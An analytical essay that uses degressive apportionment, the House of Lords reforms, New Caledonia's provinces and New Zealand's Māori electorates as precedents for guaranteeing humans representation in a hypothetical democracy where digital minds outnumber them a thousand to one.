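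Germany has 96 of the European Parliament's 720 seats for 2024 to 2029 and Malta has 6, according to Agence Europe's *Composition of European Parliament for 2024-2029 term ratified*. Germany has about 83.6 million residents, or one seat for every 870,000, while Malta has about 570,000 residents, or one seat for every 95,000. A resident of Malta therefore has about nine times as much representation as a resident of Germany.

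The treaty does not say how to divide the seats between those limits. A group of mathematicians proposed a formula in 2011, known as the Cambridge Compromise. As Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim (2011), in *A Power-Weighted Variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise*, describe it, every state gets five base seats plus a number proportional to its population, rounded up, with a cap of 96. A state with population p gets

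min(96, 5 + ⌈p / d⌉)

seats, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The divisor d is the same for every state, and officials adjust it until the seats add up to the size of the house. Rounding up gives even the smallest state one seat on top of its five, which is how the formula meets the minimum of 6. Pukelsheim (2024), in *Composition of the European Parliament*, presents the method as a mixture of one state, one vote and one person, one vote.

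EU governments have so far allocated seats in the European Parliament by negotiation. The European Council (2023) asked the Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026.

### Upper houses and a measure of inequality

Federal upper houses are often much more unequal. Every American state has always had two senators. At the 2020 census, California had 39.5 million residents and Wyoming 577,000, so a Wyoming resident has about 69 times as much representation in the Senate as a Californian. The gap was smaller at the first census, in 1790, when Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware.

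In the Swiss Council of States, most cantons have two seats and six have one. Zurich has two seats for 1.6 million people and Appenzell Innerrhoden has one for fewer than 17,000, so Zurich has almost 50 times as many people per seat. Argentina's Senate has three members from each province, although Buenos Aires province has more than 90 times as many people as Tierra del Fuego.

These ratios compare only the extremes. Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, calculated malapportionment in 78 countries using an index that covers the whole legislature. If district i has a share sᵢ of the seats and vᵢ of the population, the index is

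½ × Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|.

Malapportionment can be measured as the proportion of seats that would have to move for every district to have its fair share. The US Senate scored 0.36, and Argentina's Senate scored highest, at 0.49. Samuels and Snyder found more malapportionment in lower houses that use single-member districts. In upper houses, it was associated with federalism and larger countries.

### The same rules with a thousand digital citizens per human

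If digital citizens outnumber humans r to 1 and humans hold a share s of the seats, each human has

r × s / (1 − s)

times as much representation as each digital citizen. With r at 1,000, the main options come out as follows.

| Rule | Human share of seats | Representation per human, compared with a digital citizen | Malapportionment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to population | 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
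| Proportional to the square root of population | 3.1% | 32 to 1 | 0.03 |
| EU minimum and maximum (6 and 96 seats) | 5.9% | 62.5 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 30 seats out of 100 | 30% | 429 to 1 | 0.30 |
| One third | 33.3% | 500 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Equal representation for the two groups | 50% | 1,000 to 1 | 0.50 |

The square-root rule comes from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who argued in 1946 that one voter's chance of deciding an election shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. If each group then votes as a bloc in the legislature, giving blocs power proportional to the square roots of their populations would give every citizen the same influence. The argument depends on people voting independently, which copies of one mind may not do. The rule would also only slow the loss of human influence. If the digital population doubled every year while the human one stayed the same, the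 human share of power under the rule would fall from 3.1% to 0.1% in ten years.

The Cambridge formula gives the same 6 and 96 seats in a house of 102. Each group gets five base seats, plus one for every d citizens, rounded up. If d is 1.1 billion, the 100 million humans get one additional seat and the digital citizens get 91. The humans' share depends on the size of the house. In a house of 720 with only two groups, the cap of 96 seats per group could not apply, because most of the seats would be left empty. Humans would still have six seats, but only 0.8% of the house.

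Existing upper houses would be precedents for a fairly small guarantee. If humans were over-represented as much as Wyoming is relative to California in the US Senate, they would hold about 6% of the seats. Tierra del Fuego's advantage over Buenos Aires in Argentina's Senate would give them about 9%. Neither share is close to the third of the seats that humans would need to block laws under a two-thirds rule.

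Some American state legislatures used to be much more unequal. *Why Did a Majority of Californians Vote to Limit Their Own Power?* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Woon, 1999) reports that in 1961, 28 states based their lower houses on population and their upper houses on geography. Half had done so in their original constitutions and half by amendment. In California, the six million people of Los Angeles County had one state senator, and so did the roughly 14,000 people of a rural district. That ratio of more than 420 to 1 is almost the same as with 30 human seats out of 100. In Vermont's lower house, the ratio between the largest and smallest towns was nearly 1,000 to 1.

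But the favoured district in California had only one of 40 seats. If the seats were split equally between humans and digital minds, 0.1% of the citizens would have half of them. The 26 smallest US states have about 18% of the country's population and elect a majority of the Senate.

The ratios also make the loss to digital citizens look larger than it is. With 30 human seats out of 100, digital citizens would have 70% of the seats instead of 99.9%, so each would keep about 70% of their proportional share of representation. Germans keep about 72% of theirs in the European Parliament, and Californians keep about 17% in the US Senate. The ratio of 429 to 1 is so high mainly because so few humans share the 30 seats. A digital citizen could still object to having a lower status than a human.

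### Why courts have accepted or rejected unequal representation

The usual justification for over-representing small states is a bargain between states that could otherwise have stayed separate. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes the European rule as an agreement by populous states to be under-represented so that smaller ones can be better represented. The American states made a similar bargain in 1787, and the constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate.

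The US Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to the states' own legislatures. *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) concerned Alabama, which had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901. Some of its state senators represented 41 times as many people as others. The court held that both houses of a state legislature must represent people equally. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," wrote Chief Justice Earl Warren. Alabama had compared its upper house with the US Senate, but Warren answered that counties, unlike the original states, had never been sovereign.

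On the same day, the court struck down a plan for Colorado's legislature that a majority of voters in every county had approved. It held that a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to equal representation. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, arguing that a state may depart from equality if its plan is rational and does not systematically frustrate the will of the majority.

In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court noted that a vote in a small member state could weigh about twelve times as much as one in a large state. The court accepted this because the European Union was not a state and its members had kept their main powers, but said it would not be acceptable in the parliament of a European federal state. It added that federal states generally tolerate such large inequalities only in a second chamber.

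Some of this reasoning would help the case for human seats. Humans would hold all the political power before digital minds got the vote, so they could make guaranteed seats a condition of sharing it. This would make them more like the American states in 1787 than like Alabama's counties. But most digital citizens would not exist when the two sides made the bargain. Today's Californians were not alive when their state joined the union either, but they can move to Wyoming if they want more representation. A digital citizen could not join the over-represented group that way, so a rule based on kinds of mind is closer to a privilege of birth.

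The need for protection is a stronger argument for over-representing humans than for over-representing small states. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that Wyoming's residents don't need protection any more than other minorities do. Humans would, because they depend on food, clean air and a basic income high enough to live on, and the digital majority might not.

A human chamber alongside a proportional lower house would need a stronger justification than the Swiss Council of States or the US Senate. Every canton has at least one seat in the Council of States and every state has two in the Senate, but digital citizens would have no seats at all in a human chamber. The German court's remark about second chambers therefore supports a human chamber less than it might seem to.

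### New Caledonia

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over-represents its Northern and Loyalty Islands provinces to protect the indigenous Kanak, who became a minority as settlers and migrants arrived. The Kanak made up 41.2% of the population in 2019, according to IEOM, the central bank for France's Pacific territories. They were 95% of the population in the Loyalty Islands and 72% in the Northern Province, but 29% in the Southern Province, which contains the capital, Nouméa.

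In 1985, the French parliament divided New Caledonia into four regions, giving the South 18 seats in the territory's Congress and the others 9, 9 and 7. Members of parliament who challenged the law said it would give a majority to an ethnic group that was not a majority of the population. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, allowed the regions but struck down the seat numbers. It ruled that seats must be allocated on an "essentially demographic" basis, and that other public interests could justify only limited departures from it. François Massot, who was steering the law through the Assemblée nationale, admitted that the allocation was unbalanced but said this was justified.

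Parliament then raised the South's allocation from 18 seats to 21. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Loi sur l'évolution de la Nouvelle-Calédonie* (1985), issued two weeks after the first decision, approved the new version. The Conseil did not specify in either decision how much inequality would be too much.

After several years of violence, agreements in 1988 and 1998 led to New Caledonia's present system. *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie* (Gosselin, 2026) lists the current allocation as 32 seats for the South, 15 for the North and 7 for the Loyalty Islands. Based on the 2025 census figures in *Décret no 2025-966 du 18 septembre 2025 authentifiant les résultats du recensement* (Ministère de l’Économie, 2025), there is one seat for every 6,093 residents in the South, 3,396 in the North and 2,667 in the Islands, so the largest ratio between provinces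 is only 2.3 to 1.

A restricted electoral roll for provincial elections also protects the Kanak. *After Bougival* (Maclellan, 2026) reports that it excludes an estimated 37,492 French nationals who can vote in national elections. The roll is stricter than a waiting period that eventually lets newcomers vote, since it excludes thousands of people who have lived in the territory for more than fifteen years.

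France tried to weaken both protections in 2025. Under the Bougival accord, signed that July, the South would have had 37 seats, the North 14 and the Islands 5, cutting the largest ratio from 2.3 to about 1.4. The accord also promised later adjustments for population changes, and it would have given the vote to people born in New Caledonia or resident there for fifteen years. The FLNKS, the main pro-independence coalition, withdrew its support. According to Maclellan, leaders of its member party Union Calédonienne objected that any request for sovereign powers would need 64% of the Congress, so opponents of independence could use their larger bloc of seats to refuse it.

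The French Senate passed the necessary constitutional amendment in February 2026, but the National Assembly rejected it without debate on April 2, by 190 votes to 107. The June election therefore used the old allocation (Maclellan, 2026, *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced*).

Pro-independence lists won 26 of the 54 seats, according to the official results in the Congrès de la Nouvelle-Calédonie's *Élections provinciales* (2026). If the provinces had held seats in proportion to their populations and each had divided them in the same way, those lists would have had about 20. Their opponents still formed a majority of 28 by agreement with Éveil océanien, a party with four seats, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Congrès : une nouvelle majorité à l’épreuve des réformes* (2026).

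Six extra seats matter in New Caledonia because the two sides are almost evenly matched. In the thousand-to-one country, a ratio of 2.3 to 1 would give humans about 0.2% of the seats, too few to be useful. The Kanak also benefited in 2026 because only the parliament in Paris could change the rules, and New Caledonia's voters elect very few of its members. If digital citizens elected most of a country's national legislature, humans there would have no outside parliament to keep the rules in place.

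## How did elected majorities curtail the House of Lords?

Before 1911, Britain's House of Lords was close to design C, a chamber whose members qualify by birth and can stop any law. Most of its members had inherited their seats, and the chamber could veto any bill. Between 1911 and 2026, majorities in the elected House of Commons used four ordinary Acts of Parliament to reduce this veto to a delay of about two years, then about one, and to remove the hereditary members. The Lords consented to three of the four Acts.

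### The budget of 1909 and the threat of new peers

The Liberals won a huge majority in the Commons in 1906, but the Conservatives dominated the Lords. According to Lexden's *The bishops and the rats*, they used that position to wreck much of the government's legislation. By convention, the Lords left taxation to the Commons. In November 1909 they broke that convention by voting 350 to 75 to reject the "People's Budget" of the chancellor, David Lloyd George, which included new taxes on land.

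The Liberals' one way to overcome the veto was to add enough friendly members to the chamber to outvote the rest. The monarch could create any number of peers on the prime minister's advice. The legal scholar Barnett explains that Edward VII refused to do so until voters had approved the budget. After an election in January 1910, the Liberals stayed in office but now depended on Irish Nationalist and Labour MPs, and the Lords let the budget pass.

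The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, then set out to end the Lords' veto. A second election in December left the Liberals and Conservatives with 272 seats each, according to WorldHistory.us' *Lloyd George’s “People’s Budget,” and the Parliamentary Act of 1911, Part 2*. But the Liberals still had the support of the Irish Nationalists, who wanted home rule for Ireland and remembered that the Lords had thrown out a home rule bill in 1893. The Lords' use of the veto had given several groups a reason to end it, and together they had a majority.

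The Conservative peers first tried to bargain by amending Asquith's bill to keep their veto, with joint sittings of the two houses to settle disputes and a referendum if those failed. (Neither joint sittings nor a referendum would help a group outnumbered a thousand to one.) Their leader, Lord Lansdowne, also proposed a new chamber of 350 members, only 100 of them chosen by hereditary peers from among themselves. Asquith rejected both proposals.

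Asquith was in a stronger position because the new king, George V, had promised to create the peers he needed. Asquith listed 249 candidates. Together with the 75 peers who had voted for the budget, they would have made only 324, too few to reverse that vote, but the Liberal leader in the Lords spread word that the real number would be between 300 and 400. The threat split the Conservatives. The "Ditchers" wanted to fight on, while the "Hedgers" were willing to exchange the veto for a power of delay to keep control of the chamber.

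The Lords passed the bill on 10 August 1911 by 131 votes to 114. Lexden counts 81 Liberals, 13 bishops and 37 Conservatives in the majority, while UK Parliament's *Courtenay Ilbert Diary 1911* gives 83, 13 and 35. On either count, the Liberals would have lost without help. The Conservatives who voted with them were avoiding a worse outcome, because several hundred new Liberal peers could have passed the same bill and then outvoted the Conservatives on everything else.

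### An absolute veto becomes a delay

The *Parliament Act 1911* allowed a money bill, which deals only with taxation, public spending or government borrowing, to become law one month after it reached the Lords, even without their consent. Most other bills could become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed them in three successive parliamentary sessions, each usually lasting about a year, over at least two years. The Lords kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so MPs could not put off an election without the Lords' consent.

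A human chamber would be very weak under the same rule for money bills. A bill that only cut spending on the basic income might qualify, and the humans could then delay it for only a month. In Britain, the Speaker of the Commons decides what counts as a money bill, and no court may question the decision. In a country with a digital majority, the house that wanted the cut would choose the Speaker.

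The Lords gained more from the longer delay they could impose on other bills. The Commons used the new procedure to pass Irish home rule, which the Lords opposed, but the bill did not become law until September 1914. By then Britain was at war, so Parliament suspended the law at once, and it never took effect. The Lords could not have planned this, but they had delayed home rule long enough for the war to stop it.

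### The Commons shortens the delay

Labour won a large majority in the Commons in 1945, when the Conservatives still dominated the Lords. The Conservative leader there, Viscount Cranborne, who later became Marquess of Salisbury, accepted that the Lords should not vote down bills the government had promised in its election manifesto. This became known as the Salisbury convention. It has no legal force, but the Lords let Labour's nationalisation bills of 1945 to 1947 through, according to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005). The peers suggested technical amendments and dropped any that the Commons refused.

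Labour still expected the Lords to reject its plan to nationalise iron and steel. That bill would come late in the parliament, when a two-year delay could last beyond the next election, so in 1947 the government introduced a bill to cut the delay to one year and two sessions. Party leaders met in 1948 and narrowed their difference over the length of the delay to about three months, but they disagreed about its purpose. Labour thought it should give the Commons time to think again, while the Conservatives wanted it to be long enough for voters to learn about the issue and form an opinion.

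The talks failed, and the Lords rejected the bill in June 1948, September 1948 and November 1949. The government had held an extra six-week session in autumn 1948 to reach the third session sooner. Under the 1911 Act, a third rejection could not stop the bill, and it became law as the Parliament Act 1949 that December. This was the only one of the four Acts that passed without the Lords' consent. The Lords did win one concession, the government's agreement not to appoint the new iron and steel corporation until after the next election.

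The Commons had strengthened its power to override the Lords by using that same power, and some constitutional lawyers thought this was illegal. They argued that Parliament had delegated a limited power in 1911 and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own authority. Supporters of hunting took this argument to court to challenge the Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting with dogs. The Commons had passed the ban using the shorter timetable in the 1949 Act, so the ban would be invalid if the 1949 Act was.

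In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), nine judges of the country's highest court unanimously rejected the challenge. Lord Bingham held that the 1911 Act had restricted the Lords rather than delegated power. He said it applied to "any" public bill outside its listed exceptions, which did not include bills to amend the Act itself. The court found no basis in the Act for the Court of Appeal's view that the Commons could use the procedure for modest changes to the Lords' powers but not for fundamental ones.

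The judges disagreed about what the Commons could do without the Lords' consent. Lord Bingham thought it could first repeal the exception for bills extending a parliament's life, then pass such a bill. Lord Nicholls and Lord Hope thought this would be unlawful. Lord Steyn acknowledged that, on a strictly legal view, the Commons might even be able to abolish the Lords, but he was "deeply troubled" by the idea.

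In 2000 a retired judge, Lord Donaldson, tried to rule this out with a bill that exempted the Lords' membership and powers from the procedure, but it never became law. A human chamber with a suspensive veto would need such an exemption from the start. Otherwise the digital majority could wait out one delay to pass a law shortening all later ones.

### The hereditary members, 1999 to 2026

The Parliament Acts reduced the chamber's powers but did not change who sat in it. Governments had appointed life peers, whose seats are not inherited, since 1958, but in 1999 the chamber still had about 750 hereditary members. Tony Blair's Labour government wanted to remove them all. To avoid a rebellion, it let 92 stay temporarily, as Lawless (2026) recounts in *Lords a-leaving*. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, told the Lords that the compromise was "binding in honour" on everyone who had agreed to it.

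The 92 hereditary peers were supposed to stay only until Parliament agreed on a fuller reform. After 2002, when one of them died or retired, a by-election filled the seat with another hereditary peer. A 2016 by-election had seven candidates and three voters, according to Hansard's official report of the final debate, *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2026). The Labour peer Lord Grocott tried five times to abolish the by-elections, but a few opponents stopped every bill by talking at length. The temporary arrangement lasted 27 years, largely because it had no end date and depended on an agreement that Parliament never reached.

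In September 2024, Keir Starmer's government introduced a bill to remove the remaining hereditary members. The Conservatives accepted that Labour's manifesto gave it a mandate to stop new hereditary peers from joining, but they wanted the existing ones to stay. In July 2025, the Lords passed an amendment to let them stay by a majority of 37. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Newby later pointed out that 41 Conservative hereditary members had taken part, so they had decided the vote on their own seats. The Commons rejected the amendment by 259 votes, with 77 MPs voting to keep it.

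The Conservatives could still bargain over the hereditary members' seats. In a Commons debate on the bill, an MP accused them of holding up other legislation, including bills on employment and renters' rights, to protect the hereditary members. On 10 March 2026, the Conservatives dropped their opposition in return for life peerages for some of the departing members. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026) received royal assent on 18 March and removed the hereditary members when the session ended on 29 April.

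The House of Lords had 85 hereditary members on the day of the deal, including 44 Conservatives and only four Labour members, according to the House of Lords Library. Three had already received life peerages that the government announced in December 2025, and 26 more followed in May, so about a third of the 85 kept their seats, but their heirs will not inherit them. A digital majority could make a similar offer to the members of a human chamber, who might give up the guarantee for all later humans in return for permanent seats for themselves.

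### Did the Lords keep real influence?

The political scientist Meg Russell (2010) finds in *A Stronger Second Chamber* that the 1999 Act seems to have strengthened the Lords. Many people had expected it to weaken the chamber, because most of the members it removed were Conservatives and a Labour government was in power. Once no party had a majority, the Lords became more confident and defeated the government more often. The Commons could have reversed these defeats, but *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* found that it substantially accepted many of them, including many on important policies.

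This is good evidence that a chamber without an absolute veto can change the law. It is much weaker evidence that a chamber reserved by birth could do the same, because the Lords gained this influence after most of the hereditary members had left. Russell attributes much of this gain to a better political balance, and a chamber reserved for humans could not balance humans and digital minds in the same way.

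Sources also disagree about how much this influence matters. Unlock Democracy's *The House of Lords is increasingly illegitimate* argues that peers hold back because they know they lack legitimacy, and that they achieve only what ministers will accept. Governments have used the procedure for non-money bills just seven times since 1911, which could mean either that the Lords usually back down or that governments usually compromise. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) says nobody can accurately estimate how often the threat of an override has made the Lords give way.

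A recent case shows that delay can still defeat a bill. In 2025, the Commons voted by a majority of 23 to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose an assisted death. Members of the Lords then effectively filibustered the bill until the session ended. Supporters brought back an almost identical bill and discussed using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again, as ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) reported. But on September 11, 2026, the Commons itself rejected the new bill by 286 votes to 270, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

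The delay mattered in this case because the Commons was closely divided and the parties let their MPs vote as they liked. A similar delay could help humans when a digital majority was split or unsure. It would help much less against 70 digital members who agreed and knew they only had to wait.

An absolute veto would let a human chamber block a digital majority's laws, but using it could put the chamber at risk. The Lords lost their veto after using it against a budget that the government could take to the voters. In the 2026 debate, Lord Moore suggested that the Lords had behaved better since 1911 because doubts about their legitimacy made them careful. A human chamber might also last longer if it rarely blocked anything. But humans would most need the veto when the digital majority badly wanted a law that would harm them, which is also when using it would cause the most resentment.

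### Upper houses in New Zealand, Queensland and Denmark

Asquith only had to threaten to pack the Lords, but a New Zealand government did pack its upper house, the Legislative Council. Governments appointed the council's members and could add as many as they liked. In 1950 the prime minister, Sidney Holland, appointed about 25 people who had agreed to vote for abolition and who became known as the suicide squad. The council voted to abolish itself that year and closed on January 1, 1951. The Australian state of Queensland had used the same method in the early 1920s, even though its voters had rejected abolition in a 1917 referendum.

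Denmark's upper house, the Landsting, was harder to pack because most of its members were elected. From 1866 its electoral rules favoured the wealthy, and conservatives used it to resist the lower house until a 1915 reform ended that privilege. Abolishing it required a new constitution, approved by at least 45% of all eligible voters in a referendum. In 1939 about 92% of those who voted said yes, but they made up only 44.5% of the electorate. A second attempt in 1953 succeeded with 45.8%, helped by a popular change that let women inherit the throne.

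The Danish threshold delayed abolition by 14 years because many people did not vote. The same threshold would not protect a human chamber, since digital citizens could easily meet it without any human votes. A human chamber with a fixed number of seats, all filled by human voters, would at least be safe from the method that Asquith threatened and Holland used. The digital majority would instead have to change the constitution or the definition of a human.

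### How humans would differ from the peers

The peers were a privileged few with no special need for protection. In a 1910 newspaper article quoted by the Bodleian Libraries, Lloyd George attacked the claim of 600 Conservative peers that they were "born to control the destinies" of 45 million people, or 75,000 for each peer. Humans in the thousand-to-one country would be a much larger share of the population, and they would have a better case for a veto. Peers who lost their seats still had their property and the same basic needs as the people who had outvoted them, but humans and digital minds might not share the same basic needs.

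But most peers supported a party that could win elections, an advantage that humans would lack. The Conservatives were in government for more than half of the century after 1911 and had little reason to remove a chamber that their own side dominated, which helps explain why the hereditary members lasted so long. Humans could never win a national election by themselves, so they would have to rely on a digital party to leave their chamber alone.

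Nobody in 1912 could copy voters, so a Conservative peer who delayed a bill could hope that the next election would bring in a friendlier Commons. The electorate would be much the same size, and some voters might change their minds. Humans who delayed a bill in a reserved chamber could not count on this. The Parliament Acts now require a delay of at least 13 months in practice, and if the digital population doubled every year, the human share of the electorate could fall by more than half in that time.

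## Why have New Zealand's Māori electorates survived?

New Zealand's Māori electorates have existed since 1867, although Parliament could abolish the current seven with an ordinary law. They have survived mainly because Māori have fought to keep them and larger parties have often needed Māori support or had other reasons to leave the seats alone.

Māori also experienced something close to swamping. In 1853 New Zealand had about 56,000 Māori and 31,000 Europeans. By 1867, after years of immigration, it had about 250,000 Europeans and 50,000 to 60,000 Māori. Few Māori could vote while they were the majority, and according to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, settlers largely welcomed their exclusion because Māori outnumbered them.

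### How the seats work

At first, men needed property of a certain value to vote, and most Māori did not qualify because they owned land communally. The Maori Representation Act 1867 created four electorates, three in the North Island and one in the South, in which almost all Māori men over 21 could vote. Moon, in *‘A Proud Thing To Have Recorded’*, finds that some legislators wanted to pacify Māori, while others wanted the House to be more representative. Parliament meant the electorates to last five years, while a court converted communal land into individual titles. The conversion took longer than expected, and in 1876 Parliament extended the Act indefinitely.

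From 1896 to 1975, people who were more than half Māori by ancestry had to vote in a Māori electorate, and those who were exactly half could choose. Since 1975, anyone of Māori descent has been able to choose between the Māori roll and the general roll. Voters on the Māori roll elect the members for the Māori electorates, but since 1967 candidates have not had to be Māori. The Māori roll is therefore a separate electorate in the strict sense, but its seats are no longer reserved for Māori candidates.

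The Electoral Act 1993 tied the number of seats to the number of people who choose the Māori roll. The formula is

M ÷ (S / 16),

rounded to a whole number. S is the general electoral population of the South Island, which always has 16 general electorates. M is the Māori electoral population, which includes people on the Māori roll and a proportion of Māori children and unregistered adults. The formula produced five seats in 1996, six in 1999 and seven since 2002. About half of eligible Māori voters are on the Māori roll, according to The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained*, and there would be 13 or 14 seats if all of them were.

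A Māori electorate now has about as many people as a general one, so joining the Māori roll doesn't give anyone a vote that counts for more. This probably helps explain why New Zealand can let people declare their own descent. In the thousand-to-one country, reserving 30 of 100 seats for humans would give each human 429 times a digital citizen's representation. Many digital citizens would want to join the human roll, so the country would need a much stricter test for joining it.

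### How four seats became a ceiling

Māori were given four seats in 1867, but on population they should have had 14 to 16, according to NZHistory's *Early elections*. Each Māori seat represented at least 12,500 people, compared with about 3,500 for each European seat. Parliament seems to have settled on four because South Island members did not want the North to gain too many seats.

Māori soon asked for more seats. In 1876 a petition from 395 people asked Parliament to make the existing seats permanent and give Māori the same representation per head as Europeans. Parliament made the seats permanent that year but did not add any. *Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* (Christoffel, 2018) describes another attempt in 1885, when John Ormsby told the native affairs minister, John Ballance, that Europeans had one member for every 5,000 people and Māori one for every 10,000. Ballance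 promised to argue for equal representation. A year later, during an economic slump, he told Māori that Parliament would add no seats.

Māori then gained roughly equal representation by accident. To save money, Parliament voted in 1887 to abolish 21 European seats, starting with the 1890 election, and it rejected a proposal to abolish one of the four Māori seats as well. Christoffel calculates that four seats were then about proportionate for nearly fifty years, which corrects the common claim that Māori were always under-represented before 1996. But the number of Māori seats stayed at four for 129 years, and for most of the other eighty years that was too few. In 1986 there were 404,778 Māori and still only four seats, although by then many Māori had chosen the general roll.

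A guaranteed minimum can also work as a maximum. The law guaranteed four Māori seats and provided no way to add a fifth, so the Māori share of electorates fell from 5.3% to 4% as the total grew from 76 to 99. A guarantee for humans would have the same weakness if it set a number of seats instead of a share.

The seats also became a reason to keep Māori out of the other electorates. In 1879, Parliament gave the vote to almost all European men but kept a property test for Māori who wanted to vote in European electorates. The number of Māori who qualified fell from 2,115 to 796 by 1886. At a meeting that year, a Mr Harris asked Ballance to give Māori the same voting rights as settlers and "do away with special representation". Parties had little reason to nominate Māori for general seats, and by 1993 only six Māori had ever won one. Digital parties might likewise decide that humans already have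 their 30 seats and stop nominating them for the other 70.

Parliament was also slower to improve elections in the Māori electorates. It introduced the secret ballot for European voters in 1870 but didn't extend it to the Māori electorates until 1937.

### A simple majority could abolish them

New Zealand's Parliament can abolish the Māori electorates by a simple majority, which is 66 votes in the current Parliament of 130 members if everyone votes. Six provisions of electoral law, including the rules for drawing general electorates, are entrenched. Changing them takes either a majority in a referendum or the votes of 75% of members, currently 98. Section 45 of the Electoral Act, which creates the Māori electorates, is not entrenched. New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (Equal Protection of Māori Seats) Amendment Bill* (2023), introduced by the Labour MP Arena Williams, would have entrenched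 it.

One government has already used an ordinary law to weaken the seats. In 1975 a Labour government linked their number to the size of the Māori roll, which would have allowed it to grow. The National Party won the election that year, and in 1976 it repealed the link and fixed the number at four again (Tu Tangata, *The Maori Seats*, 1981). Parliament restored the link almost twenty years later.

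Entrenchment has even made it harder to help Māori voters. In 2022, Labour wanted to let them switch between the Māori and general rolls at almost any time, instead of once every five years. RNZ's *Overwhelming vote meet reserved provision* explains that the bill amended an entrenched section, so it needed 75% of the House. Labour therefore needed National's support for this small improvement, and National agreed on condition that nobody could switch in the three months before an election. Abolishing the seats altogether would have needed only a bare majority.

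The law professor Philip Joseph argues in *The Maori Seats in Parliament* (2008) that Parliament is right not to entrench the Māori electorates, because entrenchment should protect the basic machinery of elections, not policies that people reasonably dispute. Supporters of the seats reply that the Māori electorates should have the same protection as the general ones. Their last serious attempt to entrench the seats, a bill that passed its first reading in 2018, failed in 2019 when the New Zealand First party withdrew its support.

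### Why Parliament has kept them

Many Māori connect the seats with the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and about 540 Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The Treaty does not mention parliamentary seats, and lawyers disagree about whether it implies them. Joseph argues that its second article protects property such as land and fisheries, and that its third gives Māori only the same political rights as everyone else. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty, concluded in 1994 that the second article includes a right to separate representation. The Treaty has never legally prevented Parliament from abolishing the seats, but Māori can cite it to argue that abolition would break a promise.

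Māori have also organised to defend the seats. The first draft of the 1993 electoral law left them out. Māori leaders called a meeting at Tūrangawaewae, the headquarters of the Māori King movement, and began a campaign that persuaded the government to restore them. Without the campaign, the seats would probably have disappeared in 1996, so this is the best evidence that organising saved them. The threat of protest may also have worked later. John Key, the National Party prime minister, had promised to abolish the seats, but in 2014 he said he would not do so even if he had the votes, because it would bring "hikois from hell" (protest marches).

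For decades the major parties also had selfish reasons to leave the seats alone. Labour won all four at every election from 1943 to 1990, helped by its alliance with the Rātana Church, a Māori religious movement. Abolition was risky for National because, until 1996, all MPs were elected from electorates, and a single roll would have moved thousands of Labour supporters into general electorates that National might then have lost. But this risk cannot have been decisive, since National recommended abolition to a royal commission in the 1980s.

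Since 1996, New Zealand has used mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). Each person votes once for a local member and once for a party, and the party votes determine how many seats each party should have overall. Governments now usually need the support of several parties, which has protected the Māori seats at least twice. After the 2008 election, the Māori Party, which had won five of these seats, agreed to support National in return for a commitment not to remove them without Māori consent. In 2017, New Zealand First campaigned for a binding referendum on the seats, then dropped the demand when it formed a government with Labour.

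### The case for abolition

In 1986 the Royal Commission on the Electoral System recommended abolishing the Māori seats because it thought separate seats made Māori less powerful. Most MPs did not need Māori votes, so they had little reason to listen to Māori. Labour held the Māori seats so securely that neither it nor any other party had much incentive to compete for them. The commission wanted proportional representation with a single roll, so that every party would seek Māori votes and place Māori candidates high on its list.

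The commission proposed replacing the seats with an exemption for Māori parties from the 4% of the vote that other parties would need to enter Parliament. Parliament instead set the threshold at 5%, with no exemption for Māori parties, though any party that wins an electorate can avoid it. Abolishing the Māori electorates now would therefore remove the seats without providing the exemption meant to replace them. A digital majority could likewise abolish guaranteed human seats without adopting the protection proposed in exchange.

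Joseph argues that the commission's prediction came true and the seats are no longer needed. After the 2005 election, 15 MPs of Māori descent sat in seats other than the Māori ones. They made up 12.4% of Parliament, while Māori were 14% of the population. He wrote that the Māori seats would become reverse discrimination once these MPs' share of Parliament exceeded the Māori share of the population.

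Parliament now seems to have passed Joseph's test. In *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament*, Rātana (2026) counted 36 MPs of Māori descent out of 131, based on the preliminary results of the November 2026 election. Even without the seven Māori electorates, Māori MPs would hold about 22% of the seats, while Māori are less than 20% of the population.

The best reply is that an MP's ancestry does not determine whom the MP represents. Half of New Zealand First's MPs are of Māori descent, and their party campaigns to abolish the seats. Only the MPs for the Māori electorates depend entirely on voters who have chosen the Māori roll. The seats are also hard to call a privilege, since each represents about as many people as a general seat.

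The Māori seats sometimes give a party more members than its party vote would justify. In 2026, Te Pāti Māori (the renamed Māori Party) won five seats, although its party vote entitled it to only one. New Zealand lets a party keep such extra seats, called an overhang, and enlarges Parliament to fit them in. David Seymour, the leader of the ACT party, blames the Māori electorates for the overhang. But National also won six more electorates than its party vote justified at that election. *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum* (Oliver, 2026) reports that Seymour conceded abolition would not fully solve the problem.

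### The local polls of 2025

Local councils can have Māori wards, which work much like the Māori electorates. In 2021 a Labour government let councils create them without a referendum. In 2024 a National-led government restored the referendums, so councils that had created wards without one had to drop them or hold a vote.

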